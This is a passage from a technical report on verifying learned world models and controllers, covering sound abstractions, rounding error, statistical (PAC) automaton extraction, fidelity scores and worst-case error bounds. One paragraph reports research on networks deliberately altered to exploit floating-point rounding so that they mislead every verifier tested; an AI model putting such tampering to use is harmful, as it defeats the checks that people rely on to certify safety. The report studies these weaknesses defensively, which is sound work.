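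The edge is harder to locate when the abstraction's states are not physical quantities. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, compress a robot's position and 24 distance readings into two learned coordinates and build the grid on those coordinates. A point outside the original domain could map to the interior of the compressed one. They remove every region where this might happen and treat the rest of the plane as unsafe. They verified about 48 per cent of the compressed domain.

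Reed and colleagues call the abstraction sound, but they locate the regions by sampling, so the theorem holds with a stated confidence, which was at least 99.99 per cent in the experiments. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are smooth in a specific mathematical sense and that there is enough data to learn them accurately. In this report's terms, the abstraction is probabilistically faithful, given the smoothness assumption.

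### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most proofs about neural networks treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. In exact arithmetic, *SoftSign*, a function used inside some networks, never decreases as its input grows, so its values at the two ends of an interval bound all the values between them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that in 32-bit arithmetic SoftSign can decrease even as its input grows, so a bound taken from the two ends could miss a value.

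*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives an example much like the cart. A robot at distance p from a wall can drive forwards or stand still, and it picks a new speed v at least every T seconds. The rule "choose any v with Tv ≤ p" is provably safe in real arithmetic. But at the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and if an error turns zero into a tiny positive number, the robot hits the wall. Braking earlier doesn't help, because the same errors can push the robot forward until it reaches the wall. If the robot can reverse, it can allow for an error of up to δ by choosing v so that T(v + δ) ≤ p.

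An earlier safety proof for adaptive cruise control had the same weakness, because it relied on the car applying its maximum braking exactly. Teuber and colleagues revised the control rule and proved it safe as long as the error in the commanded acceleration does not exceed a fixed bound. They then generated code for the controller network whose rounding error provably stays below that bound. Verifying the network took 9.3 minutes instead of 2.

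Their networks are controllers, and rounding affects controllers and world models differently. The cart runs the policy, so rounding changes its real braking commands. The cart never runs the world model, which exists only for the proof. But engineers test the world model against the environment by running it on a computer, with rounding. The proof usually concerns the real-number version, so the test and the proof then apply to slightly different networks.

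For networks trained in the ordinary way, the difference seems to be small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied certificates that no image within a given distance of a test image gets a different label. On three image classifiers, it found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the usual distances, 0.14 to 0.3, found none. These results may not carry over to a control loop, because they cover single passes through a classifier, while a control loop feeds its errors back for hundreds of steps.

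Deliberate tampering is more serious. After Murray altered one classifier's weights to amplify rounding, 24 of 9,549 certified images had false certificates at the normal distance, although the classifier was almost as accurate as before. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a correct bound on the real-number network need not bound the deployed one. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of the computer's operations, and these misled every verifier they tested. An engineer who receives a world model or policy from an untrusted supplier therefore can't ignore rounding.

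The verifier also rounds. Akinwande and colleagues compute their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and do not claim that the bounds are sound against rounding errors in the library that produces them. They re-check failing runs at higher precision, so rounding errors are less likely to have affected the falsified cells than the verified ones.

### Sound and useless

An abstraction that allows a move from every cell to every other cell is sound for any network on the domain, but it is useless because it makes a crash reachable from everywhere. Murray calls a certifier *vacuous* if it certifies no input. In his comparison, an existing tool that accounts for rounding was nearly vacuous on four of five image classifiers.

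Cai and colleagues trace looseness in the earlier method of Katz and colleagues to two ordinary operations in its construction. Suppose the cart's policy brakes harder the nearer it is to the wall. The earlier method first computes the range of braking commands over a cell, then combines it with the range of positions. The combination includes the nearest position with the gentlest braking, a pair that never occurs. The method then rounds the result outwards to whole cells, and repeats both operations at the next time step. In an illustration by Cai and colleagues, all nine cells of a small grid count as reachable after two time steps, although the exact reachable set is smaller than three cells.

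On the emergency-braking system, this method could not prove any state safe. Cai and colleagues treated several steps as one large network, which keeps positions and commands paired and rounds to cells less often. This raised the number of verified cells to the 2,669 shown in the table.

Smaller cells also tighten the bounds, but halving the cell width in every direction multiplies the number of cells by 2 for each state variable, or by 32 with five variables. Reed and colleagues had this problem with a system described by six variables. A coarse grid over all six took more than 50 minutes, and they could prove that the system reaches its goal only from states already in the goal. As with the crawling cart, slow movement within large cells was part of the cause. They verified the entire compressed domain for the same task when they used two learned coordinates and fewer cells.

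## Extraction with a statistical guarantee

Proving that an abstraction covers every behaviour of a network takes a lot of computation and often leaves cells undecided. Running the network takes much less computation, so an engineer can compare it with the abstraction on thousands of random runs and use statistics to estimate an upper bound on how often the two disagree. An abstraction with such a bound is probabilistically faithful.

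### "Probably" and "approximately"

The usual form of such a guarantee is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, a term from the theory of machine learning. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, define it for a network that accepts some sequences and rejects others, and for a smaller model extracted from it. A disagreement is a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. The guarantee has two numbers:

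- ε limits the disagreement rate. A sequence drawn at random from a stated sampling distribution is a disagreement with probability at most ε.
- 1 − δ is the confidence. Over the random draw of the test data, the procedure has a probability of at most δ of approving a model that breaks the first limit.

For the cart, each sample might be a 100-step run of the network with the policy, recorded as a sequence of cells, with a starting distance between 8 and 10 m and a starting speed of up to 2 m/s, both chosen uniformly at random. A disagreement is a run that uses a move missing from the abstraction's table of allowed moves. More test runs can reduce either ε or δ. But ε is meaningful only for the distribution sampled, so a value obtained for starts between 8 and 10 m implies nothing about a start at 3 m.

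### What a clean test proves

Suppose the engineer fixes the abstraction, draws n fresh runs and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is q, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. This is less than δ whenever q is greater than 1 − δ^(1/n). So, with confidence 1 − δ,

q ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95 per cent confidence the right-hand side is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A test of 30,000 runs with no disagreements therefore certifies a disagreement rate of at most about 0.0001. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent for the same rate takes about 69,000 runs, but certifying a rate ten times smaller at 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000.

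The derivation assumes that the test runs are drawn independently and that the abstraction doesn't depend on them. If the engineer fills in the table of moves from 30,000 runs and then tests it on the same runs, the test will show no missing moves, whatever the network does.

The test still gives a limit when a few runs disagree. One disagreement in n runs raises the 95 per cent limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a general formula that allows any number of disagreements but needs many more samples. Its experiments use 600 sequences and allow up to 30 disagreements, which guarantees agreement on at least 90 per cent of inputs. That is enough for explaining a classifier, the paper's purpose, but too weak for a collision limit of 0.001. Reducing the formula's margin for sampling error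 to 0.0001 would take about 150 million samples.

### Random tests in place of an exact answer

Extraction usually needs several rounds of testing. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed extracting a *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence symbol by symbol and ends in an accepting or a rejecting state. Their targets were recurrent networks, which also read a sequence one symbol at a time but keep their memory in a vector of real numbers. The method adapts L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987:

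1. Ask the network about chosen sequences and record the answers in a table, with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending.
2. Treat beginnings with identical rows as the same state, since no ending tried so far separates them.
3. Propose the resulting automaton and ask whether it is equivalent to the network.
4. If some sequence shows that it isn't, use that sequence to extend the table, and repeat.

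The algorithm cannot answer the question in step 3 exactly by running the network, because there are infinitely many sequences. Instead, it tests a fresh random sample of sequences and accepts the automaton if the automaton and the network agree on all of them.

Each round gives a bad automaton another chance to pass by luck, so the rounds have to share δ between them. Mayr and colleagues allow round i a probability of δ/2ⁱ, and these shares never add up to more than δ. Round i then needs

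(1/ε) · (i ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

samples. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 37,000 in the first round and 99,000 in the tenth.

The rounds may also never end, because a recurrent network can in theory accept exactly the correctly nested parentheses of any depth, which no finite automaton can do. Mayr and Yovine therefore cap the number of states. If the algorithm reaches the cap while disagreements remain, a theorem still limits the disagreement rate, but the limit can be much weaker than the engineer asked for. On a network that imitates cruise-control software, Mayr and colleagues got 0.073 on average when they asked for ε = 0.01, and 0.227 when they asked for 0.001.

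### What a safe verdict yields

Suppose the model checker proves that the automaton accepts no unsafe sequence. Then the automaton rejects any unsafe sequence that the network accepts, so the two disagree on it. The unsafe sequences that the network accepts are thus a subset of the disagreements, and with confidence 1 − δ their total probability is at most ε.

For the cart, suppose that no run of the abstraction reaches the wall and that the 30,000 test runs were clean. The network could still hit the wall, but with 95 per cent confidence it does so in at most about one run in 10,000, for starts drawn as described.

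For a single property fixed in advance, such as not hitting the wall, the engineer could have got the same figure without an abstraction. If none of the 30,000 runs disagrees with a safe abstraction, none of them hits the wall, so the zero-failure bound applies directly to collisions. Mayr and colleagues prove that checking the property during learning gives the same statistical assurance as checking it afterwards on an extracted model. The abstraction helps when there are many properties, because one bound on disagreements covers every property that the abstraction satisfies, including those the engineer thinks of after the test.

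The proof requires that a single sequence can violate the property. Hong and colleagues check a different kind of property, which is whether any small change to an input would flip the classification. Their extracted automaton may be stable around a sampled input while the network isn't, because the test compared the two on that input but not on its neighbours. They state that their theorem gives a guarantee about the automaton rather than the network.

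An "unsafe" verdict has to be checked by replaying the reported sequence on the network, as with an over-approximation. The cruise-control network had to satisfy the rule that the driver can't brake twice without accelerating in between. Several extracted automata broke this rule, but when Mayr and colleagues replayed the reported sequences, the network rejected all of them. They then drew two million more sequences for each of these automata and found no real violation.

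Mayr, Visca and Yovine's *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* avoids such false alarms by learning the set of violations directly, without a model of the whole network. An empty result means, with confidence 1 − δ, that violations have probability at most ε. A non-empty result proves failure, because the algorithm only creates an accepting state after the network has produced a violation. On the cruise-control network, every run returned an empty set, taking under a second on average. The method also worked on a network that classifies DNA sequences, where every attempt to extract an automaton timed out.

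### Rare failures and chosen inputs

Suppose the cart's network drives into the wall only from starts within one 2 mm strip of floor, at speeds between 1.50 and 1.54 m/s. The sampling distribution gives such starts a probability of 0.00002. A test of 30,000 runs has a 55 per cent chance of missing them all, in which case the engineer certifies a collision rate of at most 0.0001. The certificate is correct, since 0.00002 is less than 0.0001, but "never collides" is false. If real carts behaved like the network, a fleet making 100,000 runs a day from the same distribution would have about two collisions a day. Certifying a rate of at most one in a billion would take three billion runs without a collision.

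Mayr and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a network trained to recognise correctly nested brackets of two types. The network classified 99.6 per cent of its validation sequences correctly. They ran their procedure five times at each of several settings, and at each setting one of the five runs found a sequence that the network wrongly accepts.

The guarantee is even weaker when someone chooses the inputs, because ε is an average over random starts. A person who knows about the strip can release the cart there at 1.52 m/s and make it crash every time, while ε remains 0.0001. A new charging dock could also release carts at that spot and speed by accident, and a change of policy alters which situations arise.

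In a test on computer logs, the result depended on which inputs were used. Mayr and colleagues trained a network to predict the next message in file-system logs, and classified a log as normal if the network gave it a probability above a threshold. On 33,600 test logs, half of them abnormal, the classifier never labelled an abnormal log as normal. If those logs were independent draws, the zero-failure bound limits this error to about 0.02 per cent of similar abnormal logs. They then checked whether the classifier rejects every log that contains any of thirteen message types absent from the normal training logs. Using sequences that the learning algorithm chose or sampled itself, they found violations within seconds. The two results are compatible because these sequences came from a different source than the test logs.

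### Letting the property direct the search

Random tests rarely hit long, specific sequences. With five equally likely symbols and an average length of ten, any given ten-symbol sequence turns up about four times in a billion draws. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reduces this problem by using the model checker to suggest where to look. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, give the extended version. It works like this:

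1. L* proposes an automaton, which is usually small at first.
2. The model checker looks for an unsafe sequence that the automaton accepts.
3. If there is one, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the search ends. Otherwise the sequence goes back to L* as a correction.
4. If there is none, random tests look for sequences that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such sequence also goes back to L*. A clean test ends the search with the verdict "property satisfied".

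Step 4 looks only for sequences missing from the abstraction, because extra sequences don't invalidate a safety proof in any over-approximation. As before, the final verdict means that violations have probability below ε, with the stated confidence.

To test the method, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata, trained a network to imitate each one, and wrote 138 specifications that the networks might violate. They set ε and δ to 0.0005 and allowed ten minutes per check. The table compares their method with random testing alone and with extracting a full automaton before checking it.

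| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violation | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was the fastest and needed about a tenth as many queries as random testing. But for at least 13 specifications, it missed a real violation that random testing found, so it is better for finding bugs quickly than for ruling them out.

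Its other advantage is that the small automaton can show a pattern behind a violation. In one case the violating sequence was *abcee*, and *abce* formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final *e*, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting sequence. The longest has 401 symbols, and random testing would almost never produce it. They found repeating patterns like this behind 81 of the 109 violations.

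Results also depended on how the program drew its random tests. With a five-minute limit, independent random symbols led to violations of 94 specifications. Sampling with the help of the current automaton raised this to 109, and a search guided by the network's scores lowered it to 30. The zero-failure bound, as derived above, doesn't apply to the two guided methods, because they don't draw independently from one fixed distribution. For example, the automaton-based sampler, which found the most violations, tries to avoid repeats.

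Khmelnitsky and colleagues also apply the method to adversarial changes. They call a network robust around a set of sequences if wrongly classified sequences within a given number of edits have probability below ε. Because this probability depends on how sequences are drawn, any network can meet the definition under the wrong distribution. For a sequence of 50 symbols from a two-letter alphabet, with up to five changes allowed, the altered sequences make up about two in a billion of the sequences of that length. If the distribution covers all sequences, every network counts as robust at ε = 0.01. Two of the methods in their comparison avoid this problem by drawing only from the altered sequences, but an attacker needs only one misclassified sequence, and a low probability doesn't rule that out.

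### Learning the transition probabilities

The automata above record only which sequences are possible. To compute a collision probability, a checker needs a Markov chain, and the simplest way to build one is to count transitions in sampled runs. If the runs left a cell 1,000 times and moved to a particular next cell 300 of those times, the estimated probability of that move is 0.3. A checker can use the same chain for many properties, but small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the computed probabilities.

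There is no such loss in the important case where each run starts at the dock and ends when the cart either returns or hits the wall. In the chain built by counting, the probability of hitting the wall before returning is exactly the fraction of sampled runs that ended at the wall, because the sampled runs enter every cell along the way as often as they leave it, and the chain reproduces those flows on average. About 18,400 runs are therefore enough to estimate the collision probability to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, the same as when counting collisions directly. The argument uses only the counts, so it holds even though carts in the same cell can behave differently.

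No finite sample is enough for every property in *linear temporal logic*, the language of "always" and "eventually" used earlier. Suppose a patrol cart turns left at a junction with probability 0.500 on each lap, and the learned chain has 0.501. The property "the cart turns left on more than 50.05 per cent of its first 10 million laps" then has probability below 0.001 for the cart and above 0.999 for the chain. This property can be written as a formula, though an enormous one. A similar property can be constructed for any error, however small, in a transition that recurs often enough.

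A single guarantee can cover all formulas in *computation tree logic* (CTL) because every CTL claim about a path reduces to the form "stay within one set of states until reaching another". These sets depend only on which transitions are possible, and a chain with finitely many states has finitely many such pairs of sets. The guarantee requires the engineer to already know all the states and which transitions have a probability above zero, but not how large those probabilities are.

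Knowing which moves are possible matters when some of them are rare. Suppose a slow cart parks with probability 0.001 at each step, hits the wall with probability 0.001 and otherwise keeps driving, so it eventually hits the wall with probability 0.5. If the sample contains no collision, counting gives the collision a probability of zero, and the learned chain never crashes. *Laplace smoothing* prevents this by adding a small amount to the count of every move known to be possible. An alternative is to know a lower limit on the non-zero probabilities. If every possible move has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 visits to a state will reveal any given move from it with 95 per cent confidence.

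Knowing the possible moves doesn't make the estimates accurate enough. Suppose the learned chain has 0.0015 for parking and 0.0005 for a collision. Each estimate is off by only 0.0005, but the chain's eventual collision probability is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The general limit on the error is

ℓ · η / c,

where η is the largest total error in the transition probabilities out of any one state, and c is the smallest probability of leaving the undecided states within ℓ steps. Here η = 0.001, and the cart stops driving within one step with probability c = 0.002, so the limit is 0.5, twice the actual error. To bring the limit down to 0.01, the engineer would have to reduce η to 0.00002.

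This logic also excludes probability thresholds inside a formula, such as "the cart eventually reaches a cell from which its collision probability is at most 0.001". If a cell's true collision probability is exactly 0.001, even a tiny error can push the computed value above the threshold and change the probability of the whole formula from 1 to 0.

The result is also hard to apply to a neural world model because it assumes that the sampled system is a Markov chain on the chosen states. The cart's cells don't satisfy this assumption, since the cart's position within a cell depends on how it got there. More samples don't help, because the counts converge to averages that depend on the route. Some researchers instead train the abstract states to behave almost like a Markov chain and bound the remaining difference. Even with suitable states, the sample has to include many visits to every state,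 including rare ones. If one run in 100,000 reaches a state, collecting 1,000 visits to it takes about 100 million runs.

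## Extraction supported only by tests

Many extracted automata come with no theorem, only a *fidelity score*, the share of test sequences on which the automaton and the network give the same answer. If they agree on 990 of 1,000 strings, the fidelity is 0.99. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines fidelity for any two classifiers and any data set.

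The definition allows strings from any source. If they are fresh random draws from a stated distribution, an engineer can derive a bound from the score, as with the zero-failure bound. If the engineer picked them by hand, reused the data that shaped the automaton, or kept only short strings, the automaton is only empirically faithful.

### A valid proof about an unsafe network

Suppose the delivery cart passes ten junctions and turns left or right at each. Each left turn moves the network's predicted position for the cart a little closer to a wall, and any right turn resets this drift. The network therefore predicts a collision only after ten left turns in a row. An engineer extracts an automaton with a single state, "driving", and both turns lead back to that state. A model checker correctly proves that the automaton never reaches a collision.

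There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, and the automaton agrees with the network on 1,023 of them, or 99.9 per cent. The remaining route is the only one that ends in a collision. A test of 1,000 random routes has a 38 per cent chance of missing it, in which case the fidelity score is 100 per cent. If the cart's policy turns left at every junction, the network predicts a crash on every run.

The automaton is wrong because it merges situations that look alike until the last moment. A cart that has just made nine left turns and one that has made none are both driving safely, but the next left turn has different consequences for each. A larger test would probably include the fatal route, but reporting only the average would hide the failure.

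*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example based on the game Connect-4. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that picks a column at random, regardless of earlier moves, has no information about the board, but on a grid 1,000 rows high its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

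### Fidelity scores in practice

Wang and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks by clustering. They ran a trained network on many strings and recorded its state vector after every symbol. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted these vectors into K groups, and each group became a state of the automaton. They counted the observed moves between groups and kept only the more frequent ones. Dropping rare moves makes sense for recovering a simple grammar, but in a safety check a dropped move may be the one that leads to a crash.

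For the fidelity test, Wang and colleagues trained five types of network on three of the seven Tomita grammars, simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s that researchers often use as a benchmark. They deliberately flipped four training labels to make the task more realistic. Eleven of the 15 extracted automata had a fidelity of at least 0.98. The other four scored 0.93, 0.89, 0.69 and 0.40, while a coin toss would match the network half the time. The network behind the 0.40 score classified about 99 per cent of strings correctly, so an accurate network can still yield a bad automaton. Using more clusters raised the fidelity for this type of network. Each score comes from a single trial, and none comes with a bound.

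The training and test strings were short, so Wang and colleagues also examined strings of 200 symbols. One of the grammars requires every odd-length run of 1s to be followed by an even-length run of 0s. On this grammar, the automaton extracted from an Elman network, a simple early type of recurrent network, had a fidelity of 1.00. For the long-string test, they took valid strings that an Elman network classified correctly and changed one symbol at a time, keeping the strings valid. The network accepted every changed version for only about 4 per cent of the strings. They judged the network against the true grammar, which an engineer with a real world model doesn't have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a comprehensive fidelity test is very hard, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length.

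### Comparing two guesses

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, search for disagreements more systematically. They use L*, the learning algorithm described earlier, but replace its random equivalence tests with a second model of the network. This second model divides the network's internal state space into regions and uses one sampled state from each region to decide where each symbol leads. The procedure is as follows:

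1. L* proposes an automaton.
2. The program explores the automaton and the region model side by side until they conflict.
3. It runs the network on the sequences that expose the conflict.
4. If the automaton is wrong about one of them, that sequence goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the region model is too coarse, and the program splits a region.
5. When no conflicts remain, the program returns the automaton.

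Because of step 3, every counterexample is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network, and the automaton never has more states than the network's behaviour on actual inputs requires.

But the two guesses can agree and still contain the same mistake. With the ten junctions, L* would first propose the one-state automaton, and the region model would start as a single region. The program would try one turn in each direction, find no conflict and stop. Weiss and colleagues guard against this by supplying one accepted and one rejected sequence at the start, but an engineer who has never seen the network crash has no crashing sequence to supply.

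Weiss and colleagues state that convergence does not guarantee equivalence with the network. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, the method converged on exactly the intended language. In one other, it stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

The method is much better at finding errors. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The last automaton tested was hardly better than chance on the training strings, so the extraction failed, but the error it found in the network was still real.

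### Regions chosen by the observer

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), raised the more basic objection that an extracted machine may reflect how the observer divides the state space rather than how the network works. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they produce the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering instead groups vectors that are close together, and these may have very different futures even when the cluster is tiny. Kolen started a small network from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps the points straddled the boundary between the network's two outputs, and after fifty they had spread across the whole range of states the network visits.

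Kolen's other example is a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes down whether the dot is on the left or the right. Each turn of the wheel gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. To recognise such records from wheels of every speed, a machine has to compare the lengths of two runs, which no finite automaton can do for runs of unlimited length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, three lengths have to match, and recognising the records takes an even more powerful type of machine, although the wheels are the same. Kolen concludes that "the researcher's bias" determines whether such a system looks like a finite automaton.

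This objection is a serious problem for methods that keep one sampled move per region, or only the frequent moves. It doesn't apply to over-approximations, where a bad choice of cells only makes the result less precise. Kolen makes an exception for engineers who use the network only to design an automaton and then discard the network. That exception doesn't cover a safety argument that relies on the network, because the argument's first step is a claim about the network.

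One reply is that a division into regions can be tested for consistency. It is consistent if, for each region and input symbol, all the states in the region move into the same next region. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, begin with one region for accepted states and one for rejected states, and split any region whose states move to different regions on the same symbol. They prove that if the splitting stops, the resulting automaton matches the network exactly. The proof goes step by step, like the earlier one for simulation, and works because each symbol leads from a region to only one next region. Any consistent division therefore gives a machine with the network's behaviour, so the observer's choice of division no longer matters.

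Blair and Pollack could not compute the regions exactly, so they rounded the network's states to a grid. They compared the automata from 200 by 200 and 500 by 500 grids. One network's automaton grew from 341 to 881 states, which suggests that no finite automaton fits that network. Another's stayed at two states. They call this strong empirical evidence rather than a formal proof. The result can also be very sensitive to training. Between two successive rounds of training, one network's weights moved by a distance of only 0.004, and the largest automaton from the finer grid shrank from 2,564 states to four. All these networks had just two state variables, and a grid like this isn't feasible for hundreds.

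Wang and colleagues tested stability by repeating the extraction 130 times for each grammar, with different starting vectors and numbers of clusters. For one type of network, they recovered the correct automaton in 75 per cent of trials on average, and in 50 per cent on the hardest grammar. These are good results for a benchmark, but they could recognise the correct automata only because they knew the grammars in advance.

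### Two maps of Manhattan

The best-known recent extraction produced a street map. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks received an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. Unlike the cart's network, they chose the moves as well as tracking the position. Nearly 100 per cent of their top predictions were legal turns.

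Vafa and colleagues then looked at pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A network that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after both. The best network, trained on random walks, scored only 0.50 out of 1. They also reconstructed a street map from the routes it generated. The algorithm was lenient, since it took the true intersections as given and added a false street only when it could not otherwise explain a route. The map still had streets pointing in impossible directions and crossing above other streets. As a control, they added random errors at the same rate to correct routes, which gave a much cleaner map. The network's errors also made it worse at handling detours. Without detours, 99 per cent of its routes were valid, but this fell to 51 per cent when an adversary replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turns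 it ranked lowest.

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas studied the same random-walk network's internal activity in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found almost the opposite map. They averaged the network's activity at each intersection to get a characteristic pattern. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could then read the taxi's position from the network with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they inserted the pattern for one intersection and gave the network a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6 per cent of the streets tested. Changing the encoded position also changed the network's next turn accordingly, which showed that the network uses these patterns.

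Yet the network made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of rides in a harder test with more distant destinations. The patterns for different intersections overlap, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the network can act as if it were somewhere else. Such errors are not random, which may be why the control map looked so much better. A model checker could easily prove that no route on the internal map leaves the streets, but the network's illegal moves do leave them. This is a real case of the problem in the ten-junction example, where the map is good but the safety conclusion is invalid.

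Better training reduces the problem. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained networks on the same random walks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn (*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, 2025). The reconstructed map was visibly closer to the real one. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks of equal size, and the one with this extra training stayed on the streets in 97.3 per cent of the harder rides, against 96.7 per cent for the other.

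The gap between average and worst-case performance is even larger in chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on lists of moves. Those with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time on test games. An adversary then played against them, always choosing the legal move that gave some illegal reply the highest probability. It forced an illegal move in at least 97 per cent of games against the models trained on ten million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of games that began with familiar openings, but in 86 per cent of games that began with 30 random moves by each side.

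Balogh and Jelasity also trained decoders to read the board position from the networks. In most of the models, the decoded position had little influence on the next move, and when the networks made illegal moves, the decoded board was often accurate enough to show that the move was illegal. An abstraction built from such a decoder could have an excellent fidelity score for board positions but be of little use for predicting what the network does. The intervention tests by Beckmann and colleagues rule this out for the taxi network, but they don't rule out illegal moves by that network.

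### Candidates for replay and proof

An extracted automaton can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because the engineer can replay a violation on the network to confirm that it is real. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* includes a test on seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. The networks had an average accuracy of about 99 per cent, but automata with only two states were enough to find a real mistake in every one, usually in under a second. Random testing found mistakes in all seven about as quickly, but its examples involved 13 people on average instead of two, which made it harder to see what had gone wrong.

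The engineer can also use the automaton to find a condition for a sound method to prove. Suppose that in every state of an automaton extracted for the original corridor, the cart still has room to stop. With the brakes described earlier, this means that its distance d from the wall and its speed v satisfy d > v²/4. The engineer can give this condition to a verifier that bounds the network's output over whole regions. Ignoring the Gaussian spread, the verifier tries to prove that whenever the condition holds, it also holds for the network's next prediction. If the proof succeeds and the condition holds at the start, the cart never reaches the wall in the network's predictions, even if the automaton is inaccurate.

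If the proof fails, the condition may be false or the verifier's bounds may be too loose, but the place where it fails is still informative. In the ten-junction example, the automaton suggests that the cart is always driving safely. A proof of this would fail at the states that follow nine left turns, one step before the crash that the automaton leaves out.

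## Worst-case bounds on the network's error about the environment

A program can bound a network's output over a whole cell because it can read the network's weights. For the corridor, engineers have only a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. These recordings alone cannot bound the network's worst-case error, however many the engineers collect.

### Why recordings are not enough

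The argument has three premises:

1. There are finitely many recorded transitions.
2. At least one possible situation, meaning a state together with an action, is not among them.
3. Any transition rule that reproduces all the recordings might be the real one.

The recordings and the network alone can't guarantee a bound on the network's error in situations nobody has recorded. Suppose no recording shows the cart braking fully at 3.27 m and 1.14 m/s, and the network predicts that it loses 0.2 m/s in the next tenth of a second. Any rule for the environment that fits the recordings can be changed in this one situation, so that the brakes fail and the cart keeps its speed. The changed rule fits the recordings just as well. A method that uses only the recordings and the network gives the same error bound under both rules, so any bound below 0.2 m/s is false under the changed one. A more drastic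 failure would make a larger bound false too. Knowing the network's weights doesn't help, because only the environment differs between the two rules.

The first premise is true of every data set, and the second is true whenever states are continuous. Digital sensors give only finitely many different readings, but with distance measured to the millimetre, speed to the millimetre per second and 100 braking levels, the cart has two billion combinations. Recording each of them once, at ten a second, would take about six years, and two carts with the same reading could still differ in tyre grip. The remaining option is to reject the third premise, which means assuming something about the environment, for example that brakes don't fail at one isolated speed.

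Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, make the same point about the related problem of tuning a controller on a real machine without ever trying a dangerous setting. No algorithm can do this without additional assumptions. Data cannot confirm these assumptions. Novara and Milanese (2014), in *Control of nonlinear systems*, consider the set of all functions that fit both the data and the assumptions. If the set is empty, the data have refuted an assumption, but a nonempty set shows only that the data have not contradicted the assumptions so far.

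The argument does not apply to statistical methods, because their guarantee is weaker. They limit only how often large errors occur, so the guarantee can hold even if the network fails in one exact situation, which may have probability zero.

### The coverage bound

The simplest useful assumption is that the network's error changes gradually. Write z for a situation and d(z) for the difference between the environment's next state and the network's prediction. The assumption is that, for any two situations z and z′,

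|d(z) − d(z′)| ≤ M · |z − z′|.

Here the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one variable. The number M is called a *Lipschitz constant*, and it limits how steeply the error can rise. Suppose also that every situation in the domain lies within r of a recorded one, and that the largest error in the recordings is e. Then for any z, with z′ the nearest recorded situation,

|d(z)| ≤ |d(z′)| + |d(z) − d(z′)| ≤ e + Mr.

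With e = 0.01, M = 0.5 and r = 0.02, the error is at most 0.02 everywhere in the domain. If the recorded next states can be off by up to 0.005, the bound rises to 0.025.

This bound can require many samples. Each point covers 0.04 along each axis, so a side of length 1 needs 25 points. A unit square needs 25² = 625 points, and a unit cube in six dimensions needs 25⁶, or about 244 million. With Euclidean distance, a regular grid in six dimensions would need about 57 billion. Halving r multiplies the count by 64 in six dimensions but lowers the bound only from 0.02 to 0.015, because more samples don't reduce e.

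The cart's three inputs are distance, speed and braking command. Covering their whole domain takes 250 × 50 × 25 = 312,500 points, or about nine hours of driving if an engineer could put the cart into each situation exactly once.

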